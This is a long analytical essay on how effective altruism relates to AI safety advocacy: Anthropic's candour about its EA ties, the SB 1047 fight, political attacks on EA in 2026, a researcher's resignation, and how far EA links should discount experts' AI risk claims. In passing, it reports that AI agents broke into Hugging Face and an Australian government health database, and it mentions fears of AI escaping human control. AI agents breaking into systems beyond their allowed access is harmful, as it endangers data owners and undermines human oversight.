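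Readers of Reardon's post gave reasons for leaving the label that had little to do with FTX. One had dropped it before the bankruptcy, after CEA staff and other prominent members responded weakly to a complaint. Another recalled that many people working on EA's causes in Britain had avoided the label even before 2020, partly because they thought of EA as a question rather than an identity. A third thought that people at Anthropic mainly wanted to distance themselves from EA's opinions about AI, because many effective altruists were still debating whether anyone should try to build AGI and Anthropic had obviously already decided.

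There is also a decent argument that the label makes listeners take people less seriously. One reader compared it to supporting a baseball team. If you say you are a New York Yankees fan and then predict that the Yankees will win the World Series, people will discount your prediction more than if you had only said you follow baseball. A researcher with a good argument about AI may reasonably want people to judge the argument first. But the Yankees fan is biased, so listeners are right to discount the prediction. The case for dropping the label is strongest when listeners discount far too much, for example by treating any effective altruist as an apologist for fraud.

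### What Anthropic's staff told Wired

Reardon's main examples came from Wired's March 2025 profile of Anthropic. Asked about effective altruism, Anthropic's president and co-founder Daniela Amodei said, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism." She added that she didn't identify with the terminology and it struck her as "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said she had definitely met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

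Wired printed these answers next to facts that made them look odd. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, and Askell used to be married to MacAskill. The EA Forum user burner2 soon listed many more connections in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (2025). burner2 noted that Dario Amodei and Askell were the 43rd and 67th people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Dario Amodei had also advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky.

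The most relevant fact on the list is who oversees Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can, at least in theory, exercise significant control over the company. At the time, the trust's three members were the head of CEA, a former managing director of GiveWell and the head of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported. The third member's link to EA is weaker, because she had worked in global health since before EA existed.

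Other items on the list prove very little. One is that Anthropic wants to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", and another is that Daniela Amodei and her brother had always wanted to make the world better. Lorenzo Buonanno, who defended the two women in the comments, replied that effective altruists are not the only people who want to help others.

### Declining, omitting and denying

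A person who is asked about EA can decline the label, leave out a relevant fact or deny one. Declining the label is usually honest. Buonanno imagined a Catholic who founds a company with money from Catholic investors, hires some Catholics and loses his faith ten years later. He could truthfully say that he doesn't identify as a Catholic and that his company isn't Catholic. Buonanno thought it was bad for EA if everyone who had ever dealt with it had to answer for it for life. Amodei declined the label when she said she didn't identify with the terminology, as did Hendrycks when he said he was not an effective altruist. Hendrycks also explained which of EA's ideas he rejected, which made his answer more convincing.

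Askell's answer is harder to judge because of what it left out. Effective altruists work at Google too, so a reader who knew nothing else about Anthropic might have imagined a company like Google. An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist, and knew many colleagues who did, wrote that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", although far less so than an actual EA organisation. The employee thought the quotations were fairly misleading in isolation, but also that the commenters were being uncharitable about them.

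In January 2026 Askell defended her answer on Twitter, writing that it was true, that it came from a much longer and better explanation, and that she had no control over how much of it Wired used. This is plausible, since Buonanno counted only 44 words from the two women in the passage, and the article did not include the exact question. Askell also displayed her Giving What We Can membership on her own website, which suggests she was not trying to hide her past.

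Amodei's claim not to be "the expert" came closest to a denial. Nick Laing, a frequent commenter, found it hard to see the claim as anything but a lie. He quoted the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said they were "both excited about effective altruism" and asked guests to donate to charities that GiveWell recommended. Another commenter answered that marrying an expert doesn't make someone an expert. The website shows that she had known what EA was and had liked it, but not that she was an authority on it, so her words may well have been literally true. Still, most readers would have concluded from them that she knew little about EA, and she had good reason to expect that. The answer was evasive, but the evidence doesn't justify calling it a lie. Reardon declined to call either woman's words lies, and allowed that Wired might have quoted them unfairly.

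One interview also can't establish that Anthropic had a policy of hiding its history, which burner2's title and some comments implied. Daniela Amodei gave a better answer in a later magazine profile, comparing herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without having a political affiliation. EA Forum users who discussed the new answer mostly found it more accurate, though one suspected that mockery of her first answer had prompted it.

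### Did evasion do more harm than the label?

Reardon thought the evasive answers did more damage than a frank one would have. Anyone who knows enough to ask an executive about EA probably knows about her connections already, so she has little chance of hiding them. He suggested that Amodei could have said, for example, that her husband was prominent in EA, that she limited her own involvement to donating part of her income, and that at work she focused on developing safe AI. Such an answer keeps some distance from EA and takes only a few seconds. A PauseAI campaigner who no longer identified with EA as much described doing something similar, always explaining the connection when asked and endorsing the movement's principles.

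The evasion clearly made some people who cared about AI safety trust Anthropic less. Lukas Gloor, who had been inclined to defend the company's difficult trade-offs, wrote that its leaders probably lacked the integrity to handle great power if they could not manage an easy question about their past. Another commenter, Jason, had not expected people to be surprised. He wrote that nearly all executives of large companies talk like this, and that FTX should have taught effective altruists that shared values are weak protection against money and power.

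It is less clear that the harm went much further. If Reardon is right that hardly anybody outside EA cares about it, few outsiders will care that an executive was evasive about it. Anthropic's investors did not seem to mind. Nolan reports that the company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it, but people in that movement have more serious disagreements with Anthropic than the two quotations in Wired.

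Other effective altruists complained about unfairness more than dishonesty. Ben West argued that organisations which take staff and money from EA without acknowledging the benefit will leave too few people willing to support it. Reardon called this a free-rider problem. Each person who drops the label may gain a little, while the people who keep it look more isolated and suffer more from the association. This is a good reason for successful people who still believe in EA to speak up for it, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep a label they no longer accept.

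In his October 2025 essay, MacAskill called the preoccupation with EA's brand a "PR mentality" and said he wanted people to ask instead which ideas are true, important and underappreciated. He understood why people had thought this way just after FTX collapsed, and didn't claim to know what they should have done then. But he thought the habit had lasted too long and was making EA worse at its main task. He believed the best options often do far more good than decent ones, so a movement that avoids awkward conclusions could easily do only a tenth of the good it might have done.

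MacAskill accepted that conventional public relations could work for a very large company or a politician. That exception would now cover Anthropic, whose executives have shareholders to think about and lawyers who check what they say. A research group or a charity has much less to gain from caution. He was also criticising caution about ideas, whereas the Wired dispute was about facts. A company can be frank about facts even if it is careful about which ideas it discusses.

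In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, Reardon worried about people who stop thinking of themselves as anything except AI safety workers. He didn't object to leaving EA in the background, since labels put off some useful allies, but he thought many people had gone on to disparage it. He thought they were also losing a way to check their own work, because someone who regularly has to explain why an AI policy project matters more than the suffering of animals on factory farms will find it harder to keep working on something trivial. He doubted, for instance, that easing the regulatory burden on developers who build on other companies' AI models mattered more than that suffering.

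A person can make that comparison without calling themselves an effective altruist, and Reardon named several AI researchers who he thought had kept the habit. The habit is probably harder to keep up alone, because the question may not come up if nobody at the office works on malaria or animal welfare, or knows anyone who does.

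## Has separation protected AI risk advocacy from attacks on EA?

Dropping the EA name did not stop opponents from attacking AI risk advocates as effective altruists. Between 2024 and 2026, the attacks spread from a dispute over a California bill to the White House and the Defense Department. Other critics accused EA of being too friendly with AI companies. These criticisms do not seem to have made the public less worried about AI, although people had many other reasons to worry.

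### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training an AI model to write and follow a plan for preventing disasters, such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage, and to have a way to shut the model down. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was one of the bill's sponsors, which in California are outside groups that propose a bill and often help write it.

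Supporting the bill did not require concern for future generations, and Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, said he was not an effective altruist. Opponents still called the bill an EA project and pointed to CAIS's donors, who included Bankman-Fried. *The past and future of AI safety*, an essay by an opponent, claims that CAIS and Hendrycks drafted the bill "in all but name". They may well have written much of it, which is normal for a sponsor.

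The essay also claims that almost everyone relevant outside EA had opposed the bill for months, citing hundreds of academics, including Yann LeCun, and senior Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. But Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and both houses of the legislature passed it comfortably. Opponents could trace CAIS's money to FTX, but they could hardly tie Hinton to it, so to present the bill as EA's they had to leave out some of its best-known supporters.

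Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He did not mention EA, and heavy lobbying by technology companies was enough to explain the veto. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans. The accusations about EA had clearly not prevented California from passing a law on AI safety.

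### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, made a similar charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would hurt its smaller competitors. Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, which the company had supported, spared small developers.

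A month later Sacks had a broader theory. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of EA billionaires with Bankman-Fried among its funders. By then Bankman-Fried had been in custody for over two years and the FTX estate had clawed back many of his donations, so he could not have been paying for a campaign. But he was probably the only effective altruist most readers could name.

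Sacks was right that EA had a lot of money. According to *Misanthropic altruism*, a hostile essay in Compact, six EA-aligned grantmakers gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. But EA's grantmakers also fund a lot of work outside AI. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, says that global health and development has received much more than AI for many years (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, AFP via eNCA, 2026).

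The theory that EA's donors spent heavily to make Americans dislike AI also fits poorly with what the public fears. In the 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI. Those donors cared most about existential risk, so it would probably have ranked higher if their spending had turned Americans against AI.

### From one resignation to "Americanism"

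After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked EA by name in February 2026, accusing the company of using EA's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. The dispute was about the terms on which the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models, and a company with no EA history could have refused for the same reasons.

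The larger campaign began after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, but did not call it fake. According to Coxon, researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

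Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, though the same person can be counted more than once. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and proposed that companies keep building but slow the pace at the frontier.

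The administration responded early the following week. On Monday 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that it was all a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Department of War then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. It also reports that Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", and that Sacks referred again to what he calls the Doomer Industrial Complex.

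*Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in memes. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, describes the attacks on EA, a movement few Americans had heard of, as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it turned into legislation. The Trump administration feared that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. EA was also an easy target because its members are, according to surveys, mostly male, white, highly educated and left-leaning, and some have argued for open borders.

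Fortune's explanation fits the order of events, since the post about Americanism appeared within a week of Coxon's resignation, while company leaders were calling for a slower pace. It also fits a memo in which the White House accused EA of putting "shrimp over families". Some effective altruists fund work on the welfare of farmed shrimp, but this has nothing to do with whether an AI system could escape human control. People whom the public takes for effective altruists may have to defend that work before they can discuss AI.

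The campaign does not seem to have reassured people. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. But one poll cannot show a rise, and "at least a moderate risk" covers a wide range of opinions. Coxon's posts had also spread for several days before the Department of War mentioned EA, so some of the growth probably happened before then.

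### Was Coxon's resignation an EA operation?

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and runs a project that aims to build it, published the most detailed case against Coxon on 15 September. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom who joined the industry and then chose his moment, with help from an EA network skilled at handling the media.

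Goertzel's evidence is mostly about Coxon's past. In 2021, before he worked on large language models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two EA funds. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel took this figure from a research group's reading of the foundation's filings, and conceded that it was "online gossip at this point" because the individual records no longer seemed to be public. He also noted that 80,000 Hours had long encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within, and that Coxon had told TIME he hoped to move into public communication about AI.

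If these details are right, Coxon probably worried about AI before he took the job, rather than becoming frightened by what he saw there. Readers could reasonably want to know that, because it makes his resignation weaker evidence that working inside a frontier company makes a person afraid of AI. His resignation is still evidence about how the companies behave.

But none of this shows that anyone else planned the resignation or made news of it spread. Goertzel himself thought Coxon's fear was heartfelt. A scholarship four years earlier is weak evidence of an organised media campaign, and people who leave a company over its conduct usually choose when to say so.

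Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had offered a simpler explanation five days before Goertzel's post. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that many people had already tried to raise the alarm, with little effect outside their own circles. By September, outsiders had become more attentive because of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and because OpenAI had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Lambert thinks Coxon "stumbled into" this situation with no idea of what would follow.

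The comparison with Leike supports Lambert. Leike had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI and made similar complaints when he left, and his announcement had about six million views. If a network could produce a worldwide sensation whenever it liked, Leike would have been a better choice than Coxon. An organised group may well have helped to spread Coxon's posts, but the public's mood better explains the difference in scale.

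Hubinger's agreement also made Coxon's past less important, because Hubinger was speaking about his own employer and field. He was not fully independent, since he had worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute before joining Anthropic. But anyone can check the claim that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence by asking Anthropic, and Hubinger, as an employee, had in effect answered.

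At the end of October, a conservative student newspaper at Stanford extended the accusation from Coxon to the whole debate. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown through political action committees, charities, research groups and advocacy organisations. EA donors do fund many such groups, and campaigners normally plan ahead, as technology companies did when they fought SB 1047. An organised campaign could explain why so many advocates were ready with the same proposal, but it explains less well why millions of people were suddenly willing to listen.

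### EA answers in its own name

EA's organisations had avoided big media campaigns since FTX, but the attacks led some of their leaders to speak publicly again. Robinson told AFP that EA's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that the movement could explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity. He also said it would be false to equate EA and AI safety. Giving What We Can's head, Sjir Hoeijmakers, thought it was good that EA had no leader, even if this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

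Robinson's distinction is accurate, but it helps a malaria charity more than an AI safety group. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Abi Olvera (2026), a former diplomat and long-time EA member, draws a similar line within AI safety. She complains that people were judging EA by its loudest minority, and says many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill us all. Her argument may improve EA's image, but partly by distancing EA from people like Hubinger.

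The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on our duty to save distant strangers helped inspire EA, took nearly the opposite approach. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) defends EA's work on AI along with its charity. He argues that effective altruists had warned for a decade that AI might not follow our wishes, and that recent break-ins by AI agents at Hugging Face and an Australian government health database proved them right. He also says that effective altruists inspired the leaders of AI companies to call for a slower pace.

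Singer was claiming credit for the influence that Sacks had complained about. If Singer is right, an AI company that asks for a slowdown cannot convincingly deny that EA played a part.

Singer also cites The Economist's finding that most people familiar with EA's principles support it, and a poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the pace of AI development. The first result resembles what Rethink Priorities found in 2025, before most of the attacks. But people who know EA's principles are a small and unusual group, so their support is weak evidence of what people who first heard of EA from the Department of War think of it.

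### Too close to the AI companies?

While officials accused effective altruists of trying to stop AI, other critics accused them of helping to build it. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA is too close to the industry and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which has also published Hendrycks's attack on utilitarianism at AI companies. Some of the people who most feared extinction now wanted EA out of the way, so the criticism no longer came only from people who thought extinction was a distraction.

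Anthropic's share sale on 19 November greatly increased the money at issue in this complaint. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that it ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, well above the $1 trillion that Nolan had given.

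Some people had gone to work at Anthropic on EA's advice and received shares there, and some of them want to give part of that wealth to AI safety. The recipients could include groups that test Anthropic's models or campaign for laws to restrain the company. Even if donors never gave such a group instructions, it would have more to spend when Anthropic did well and less if regulators slowed the company down.

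The sums could far exceed the field's existing budgets. A 1% stake in Anthropic would be worth $17.5 billion at the company's first-day value, equal to 14 years of giving by the six EA-aligned grantmakers at the rate Compact reported. The founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth does not commit them to giving it to EA.

In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, published two months before the sale, Émile Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that billions of dollars will flow to the EA movement. Torres begins the case against EA with Bankman-Fried, then turns to Wytham Abbey and a whistleblower's claim that MacAskill had a $10 million budget to promote his book. These complaints are about hypocrisy in EA, and they matter less to whether Anthropic is safe than the question of who will pay the people checking it.

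Calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" goes too far, even by the account of the employee who found the company's answers to Wired misleading. But its shares can still make EA's donors less independent.

In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic, 2026), Gyauch-Lewis argues that rich people in Silicon Valley embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The essay calls the Department of War's post "seemingly unprompted", which overlooks Coxon and the calls for a slowdown. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes EA for increasingly giving its money to other effective altruists. It also reports that Manifund, a fundraising body connected with EA, had recently hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, who had pleaded guilty to her part in the FTX fraud. The hire gave critics a new link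 between EA and FTX four years after the bankruptcy, though people may deserve a second chance after prison.

On the day Anthropic went public, Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama series about Bankman-Fried and Ellison. In a Fortune commentary, *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, the economist Scharpf (2026) uses the coincidence to argue that promises of future giving help the industry excuse reckless ways of getting rich. She adds that development economists had worked out how to measure the value of charity before EA existed. She also finds it contradictory that Anthropic's prospectus contained more than 90 pages of warnings to investors about dangers that included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

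The contradiction is real, but the warning is poor evidence for it, because a company that sells shares has a legal duty to disclose serious risks. Scharpf also mentions that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demands earlier that year, which is hard to explain if its principles were only an excuse for making money.

Amodei answered that Anthropic could compete and still hold back. On the day of the sale he called the conflict between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared AI development to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and said Anthropic was choosing to drive at perhaps 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes him saying that an "obsession with safety" had been in the company from the start.

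With his car comparison, he answers the charge that Anthropic never holds back, but he also concedes that the company is moving faster than before. Outsiders cannot easily check how fast it is moving, and shareholders may not be happy with its current pace for long. Singer gave EA's best answer, which is that people in EA helped persuade company leaders to ask for a slower pace. Williams could reply that asking for a slower pace is very different from stopping.

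Some people spoke out despite their close ties. Hubinger criticised his employer's readiness two months before the sale, when he presumably had a lot to lose, and Goertzel reports that Coxon left two months before his shares were due to vest. But these cases are notable because they are unusual, and nobody can count the employees or grantees who chose to stay quiet.

### What the attacks can show about separation

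People who had declined the EA label were still associated with it. Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, and eNCA describes Dario as a key figure in EA's early days who now distances himself from the movement. Reporters were mentioning such denials alongside the connections to EA, as Wired had done in 2025, so the denials had become part of the story. As late as 6 December, *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall, treated EA, Anthropic and Bankman-Fried's fraud as one subject.

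Anthropic had separated from EA mostly in name and still had family and staff ties to the movement, so this doesn't show that separation had failed. Hinton is a better test because he never had these ties. The officials' best-known attacks that September were on EA and Amodei rather than on him, so independence may have protected him. But Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon and supporting regulation, which gave the administration reasons to attack Amodei that were unrelated to his past.

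Complete separation would not have prevented the attacks either. When Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, he was dismissing Hinton's warning as much as any effective altruist's. An administration that wanted no regulation would probably have accused the people asking for it of something else, perhaps of working for China or a competitor.

Growing public concern about AI doesn't prove that separation worked either. Concern could have grown because of Coxon, the break-ins by AI agents or AI's successes in mathematics, regardless of what anyone called the people giving the warnings. It might have grown faster without the attacks. Since so few Americans had heard of EA, many people who saw the slogan about Americanism may not have known which side of the AI debate it was aimed at.

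A national average could also hide a loss of support in one party. Forlini reports that some people feared the attacks would break up the emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules. If Republicans came to see AI safety as a left-wing cause while Democrats became more worried, the average might not fall, but a law that needed votes from both parties would be harder to pass. To test for this, a pollster could give Republicans and Democrats the same warning about AI and tell only half of each group that it came from an effective altruist.

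## When is a link to EA a good reason to doubt an AI risk claim?

A link to effective altruism (EA) is sometimes a good reason to trust a speaker less, but it can't show that the speaker's claims about AI are false. How much the link should count depends mainly on whether listeners can check the claims themselves or have to take the speaker's word for them.

### Arguments and testimony

The step from a 1% chance of human extinction to 80 million expected deaths is an argument, and anyone can check the multiplication without knowing who funded the work.

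Believing testimony depends on trusting the speaker. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. You have far more reason to believe it from a mathematics professor than from a nine-year-old. In another example, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You would probably believe the descriptions until you opened your eyes and saw that the speaker was wearing a blindfold.

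The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes reductionists, who think we need positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable before we believe them. Other philosophers, such as Tyler Burge, think we may believe people by default unless we have stronger reasons not to. On either view, learning that a speaker has a lot to gain if we believe them can weaken our reasons to trust them.

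Most warnings about AI mix argument and testimony. A warning might, for example, multiply a 1% chance of catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. The multiplication is easy to check, but the probability is usually somebody's judgement, as was Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten. A reader who accepts such a figure because its author seems careful is relying on testimony, even if the figure is part of an argument. So a link to EA may well affect how far to trust the probability, though it is irrelevant to the multiplication.

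### Why Bankman-Fried's money refutes nothing

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the genetic fallacy as trying to discredit or support a claim by citing its origin when the origin is irrelevant. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany introduced some, but this is no argument against them, because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

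Guilt by association is the similar mistake of concluding that someone must be wrong because of the company they keep. The encyclopedia's example is Dean Acheson, President Truman's secretary of state, whom opponents called soft on communism because he invited liberals to cocktail parties. Acheson had in fact designed the policy of containing Soviet power.

Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, explains what is wrong with reasoning like "Bankman-Fried funded it, so it is false." The conclusion only follows if everything he funded was false, which is absurd. His family's foundation also supported journalism at ProPublica, and nobody concludes that ProPublica's stories were untrue. A critic could argue instead that most of the claims he funded were false, but showing this would require checking those claims one by one, and anyone able to do that could simply check the claim about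 AI.

A belief can have a ridiculous origin and still be true. Ward imagines a man who believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 only because he hit his head as a child.

Ward nevertheless defends a more modest use of a claim's origins, which is to show that we have less reason to believe it than we thought. When a drug company pays for a study that favours its own drug, readers should examine the methods more closely, though the results may be correct. Likewise, a planning commission may ask for independent evidence if the neighbour who proposed a shopping centre would profit from it.

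A belief's origin can also be a reason to accept it. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, points out that we trust a chess computer's move because we know how the program searches, even though we can't evaluate all the possibilities ourselves.

Ward adds that such criticism has to be made case by case. The Center for AI Safety received FTX money, which is a reason to look carefully at its claims but not at those of a researcher who never received any.

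### Interests, selection and copying

A researcher whose salary comes from donors who fear extinction has some reason to keep finding the danger serious. An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company has mixed interests. Warnings may make the company look responsible or lead to rules that burden its rivals, but a long pause in AI development would probably hurt the share price. Both people may have ties to EA, so the tie alone doesn't show which way either is likely to be biased.

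A person's interest in a claim is also a reason to treat it with caution, but not to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies find that their pollution is within legal limits. Such studies are self-serving but may still be sound. People deserve extra credence when they speak against their own interests, as Evan Hubinger did when he said that his employer had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

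Funding can skew a field even if every researcher in it is honest. If donors mainly support people who already think the risk is severe, those people will make up most of the field. A survey of researchers will then show broad agreement, although nobody changed their mind for money.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, explain why work on AI risk is especially vulnerable to this. A donor to an environmental charity can count wildlife or measure water quality, but nobody can measure whether a grant prevented extinction. Donors therefore use indirect signs of success, and choose those signs based on what they already believe about AI. A mistaken belief could guide their grants for years without any result to correct it. In the early years, universities had no established programmes in the subject, so donors also had to choose among people without the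 usual qualifications, which left more room for personal judgement.

Agreement is weaker evidence when people have copied each other. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally good classmates. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. Normally the cheat should favour the answer that two of them gave, but if Chad copied from Beth, the cheat has no reason to prefer it to Anna's.

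Barnett's test is whether you could have predicted one person's opinion from another's. He imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one woman, Dawn, who tells it from head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, each answer is about equally likely to be right, because the millions have all used the same method. A thousand graduates of the same AI safety course, all persuaded by the same argument, may be in a similar position to the millions.

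Some philosophers think this goes too far. Jennifer Lackey, whom Barnett is answering, argues that Chad's agreement is still some evidence if he checked Beth's working, or at least made sure she was good at logic. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, also denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts holds in general. The objection partly applies to AI safety, since many people who take an introductory course argue with it, and some leave unconvinced. Those who stay have not simply copied their teacher, though they have probably heard the teacher's case in more detail than the case against it.

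### Four endorsements worth one and a half

In this example with invented numbers, a reader starts out thinking that a claim about AI has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Four experts then endorse the claim. Each would be three times as likely to endorse it if it were true as if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Each independent endorsement multiplies the odds by 3.

If the four experts are independent, they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, raising them from 1:4 to 81:4. That is a probability of 81/(81 + 4), or about 95%.

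Now suppose the experts took the same course, have the same friends and live on grants from the same donor, so that their four endorsements count as only 1.5 independent ones. The reader multiplies the odds by 3 to the power of 1.5, or about 5.2. The odds become 5.2 to 4, a probability of about 57%.

The reader's confidence has fallen from near certainty to 57%, though nobody has found a mistake in what the experts said. But 57% is still much higher than 20%. Even if three of the experts had blindly copied the fourth, the odds would be 3 to 4, or about 43%. Moving in the same circles makes the experts' endorsements weaker evidence for the claim, but it doesn't make them evidence against it.

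A speaker's interests affect how strongly their endorsement supports a claim. If an expert would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the endorsement is not evidence for the claim.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In a simple model, n sources whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent sources. If r is 0.56, four sources are worth about 1.5, and a thousand are worth only about 1.8. Nobody has measured how many independent opinions AI safety's endorsements are worth, and 1.5 could be much too low or too high.

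This formula is for numerical estimates, so it is at best a rough guide to endorsements. But it suggests why a long list of signatures from one community can add little. In the example, a thousand insiders would bring the reader to about 64%, while the original four plus one independent outsider would bring the reader to about 80%.

The same discount applies to sceptics paid by AI companies. Suppose four of them deny the claim, and each would be three times as likely to do so if it were false. Starting again from 20%, four independent denials would reduce the probability to about 0.3%. If the sceptics' shared employers and investments reduce the factor for each denial from 3 to 1.5, the probability falls only to about 5%. Someone who discounts EA's experts but not the companies' experts will be far too confident that the claim is false.

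Companies can also influence which opinions the public hears. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides.

### Did EA money decide what to worry about?

Even if no individual speaker is biased, EA's donors may have led the field to study the wrong risks. Timnit Gebru had accused them of steering AI research, and Politico had traced their money to Congress. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a broader case on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates how automated systems affect people.

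AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but objects that they always count for more than present harms in longtermists' calculations. The probabilities in these calculations come from experts' personal judgements, because nobody can observe repeated trials of an AI catastrophe. Loi and colleagues think this method also neglects values that are hard to put into numbers, such as dignity and justice. On their view, a gain elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

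This is a good objection to ranking extinction above everything else, but it is less relevant to whether AI could cause extinction. Some people who reject longtermism also fear that it could.

Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists overlook dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could prevent countries from cooperating and leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as AI escaping control. They concede that establishing how common the bias is would take empirical research. They also mention in a note that William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom they criticise, include AI-enabled autocracies among the great challenges ahead, which is slight evidence against the bias.

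The paper is weakest on how far the money has distorted research. One note relies on job adverts that Anthropic and OpenAI had posted by 29 August 2025, which seemed to offer fewer research jobs on AI's effects on society than on speculative dangers. But adverts list vacancies, not spending, and they reflect the companies' hiring decisions rather than EA grants.

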